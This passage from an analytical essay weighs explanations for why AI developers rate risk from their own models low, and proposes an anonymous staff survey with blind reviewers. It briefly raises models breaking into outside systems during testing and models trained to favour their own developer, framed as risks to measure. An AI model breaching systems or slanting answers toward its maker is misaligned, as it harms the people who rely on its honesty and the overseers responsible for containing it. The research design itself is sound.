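A sixth explanation, and a serious one, is that the ratings are strategic. Critics who dismiss developers' warnings about AI as hype may be right that the developers don't believe them. Rating the risk from their own models as low would reassure customers and give plaintiffs less to use in court. A company could therefore rate the risk as high for society and low for itself without believing either rating.

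This explanation fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity vested, because staff have to stay six. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he accused that company of recklessness in the same announcement. His remark that senior people sound more frightened in private also counts against the strategic reading. VandeHei and Allen found something similar in months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, though anyone talking to a journalist has an audience in mind.

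Anthropic's share sale is evidence for both sides. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Such a warning would be unusual in an advertisement. But any company has legal reasons to list its risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic presented the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI, so the warning also served as a sales pitch.

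The warnings did give critics arguments to use. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), on the eve of the sale the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have since signed. The sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. If warnings do so little harm to a sale, they are weak evidence of sincerity, and actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence.

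For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the leaders are sincerely frightened or just being shrewd. Karpf, for example, argues that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power, and that conclusion applies either way.

### A study that could tell the explanations apart

Nobody seems to have asked staff at AI developers for all the estimates needed to settle this, but parts of the method exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, METR has reviewed one company's reasoning, and Rao and colleagues have compared developers' own lists of risks with researchers' lists and with real incidents.

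*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides another precedent. Researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same survey question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. More expensive models gave higher figures, and more reasoning barely changed the answers. The models may simply be repeating much the same training text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right. But the experiment does show that one question with one definition can produce comparable answers across developers. A simple extension would ask each model about its own developer and named rivals, to test whether training had made it favour the company that built it.

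The most useful study would be an independent survey of 30 employees at each of five developers, all of whom have seen their company's safety evidence, with a guarantee that no employer sees an individual answer. Each person would estimate the chance that a defined catastrophe will come within ten years from their own company's models, from each named rival's, and from the field as a whole, including governments and newcomers. They would give separate estimates for the models that exist today. They would answer in numbers, on a form that allows fine distinctions below 1%, because METR learned almost nothing from a form whose lowest option was "below 50%".

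Three additions would separate the explanations further:

- Half the participants rate "a typical rival" before they see any names, and a random half read the rivals' safety evidence before answering.
- The survey varies at random how many developers the question mentions, and asks what the participant's own company ought to do.
- Participants say whether they would want their company to stop if the others verifiably stopped, and how much of its work rivals would take over if it stopped alone.

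Meanwhile, outside reviewers rate the same models from files with the companies' names removed. They should also guess which company each file came from, since a specialist may recognize a model from its test results.

Each participant's answers could pass the coherence test even if the group's answers fail it. Suppose every participant puts the risk from their own company at 1%, from each of four rivals at 3%, and from the whole field at 10%. Each participant's company figures add up to 13%, which is enough to cover the 10%. But the five companies' figures for themselves add up to only 5%. If the blind reviewers put every company at 3%, the staff underestimate the risk from their own employers. If the reviewers put every company at 1%, the staff overestimate the risk from their rivals, and their 10% for the field is too high unless outsiders account for the rest.

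| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Staff estimates for their own companies add up to the field's, and blind reviewers agree with them | Accurate difference |
| Staff rate their own company safer than rivals' staff and reviewers do, and shared evidence narrows the gap | Optimism bias |
| Staff agree with the reviewers in private, but their company publishes something lower | Organizational production |
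| Staff agree with the reviewers, but expect less of their own company when the question mentions more developers | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Staff agree with the reviewers and would want to stop if the others did | Collective-action framing |
| Staff privately put the field's risk well below what their leaders say in public | Strategic alarm |

More than one row could come out true, and at different companies.

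A study like this would need the developers' cooperation. Anthropic kept a veto over METR's early reviews, so the study would also need a promise, made before anyone saw the results, that they would be published. Volunteers might be the most worried employees, so the group would have to choose employees at random and report how many refused.

Even a perfect version of the survey would only reveal disagreement, because nobody can check a ten-year forecast of catastrophe in time. The survey should therefore also ask about events that can be checked within six months, such as whether a model from each company will break into an outside system during testing. If staff turn out to be right about their rivals' accidents and wrong about their own, their longer forecasts about their own company should be trusted less too.
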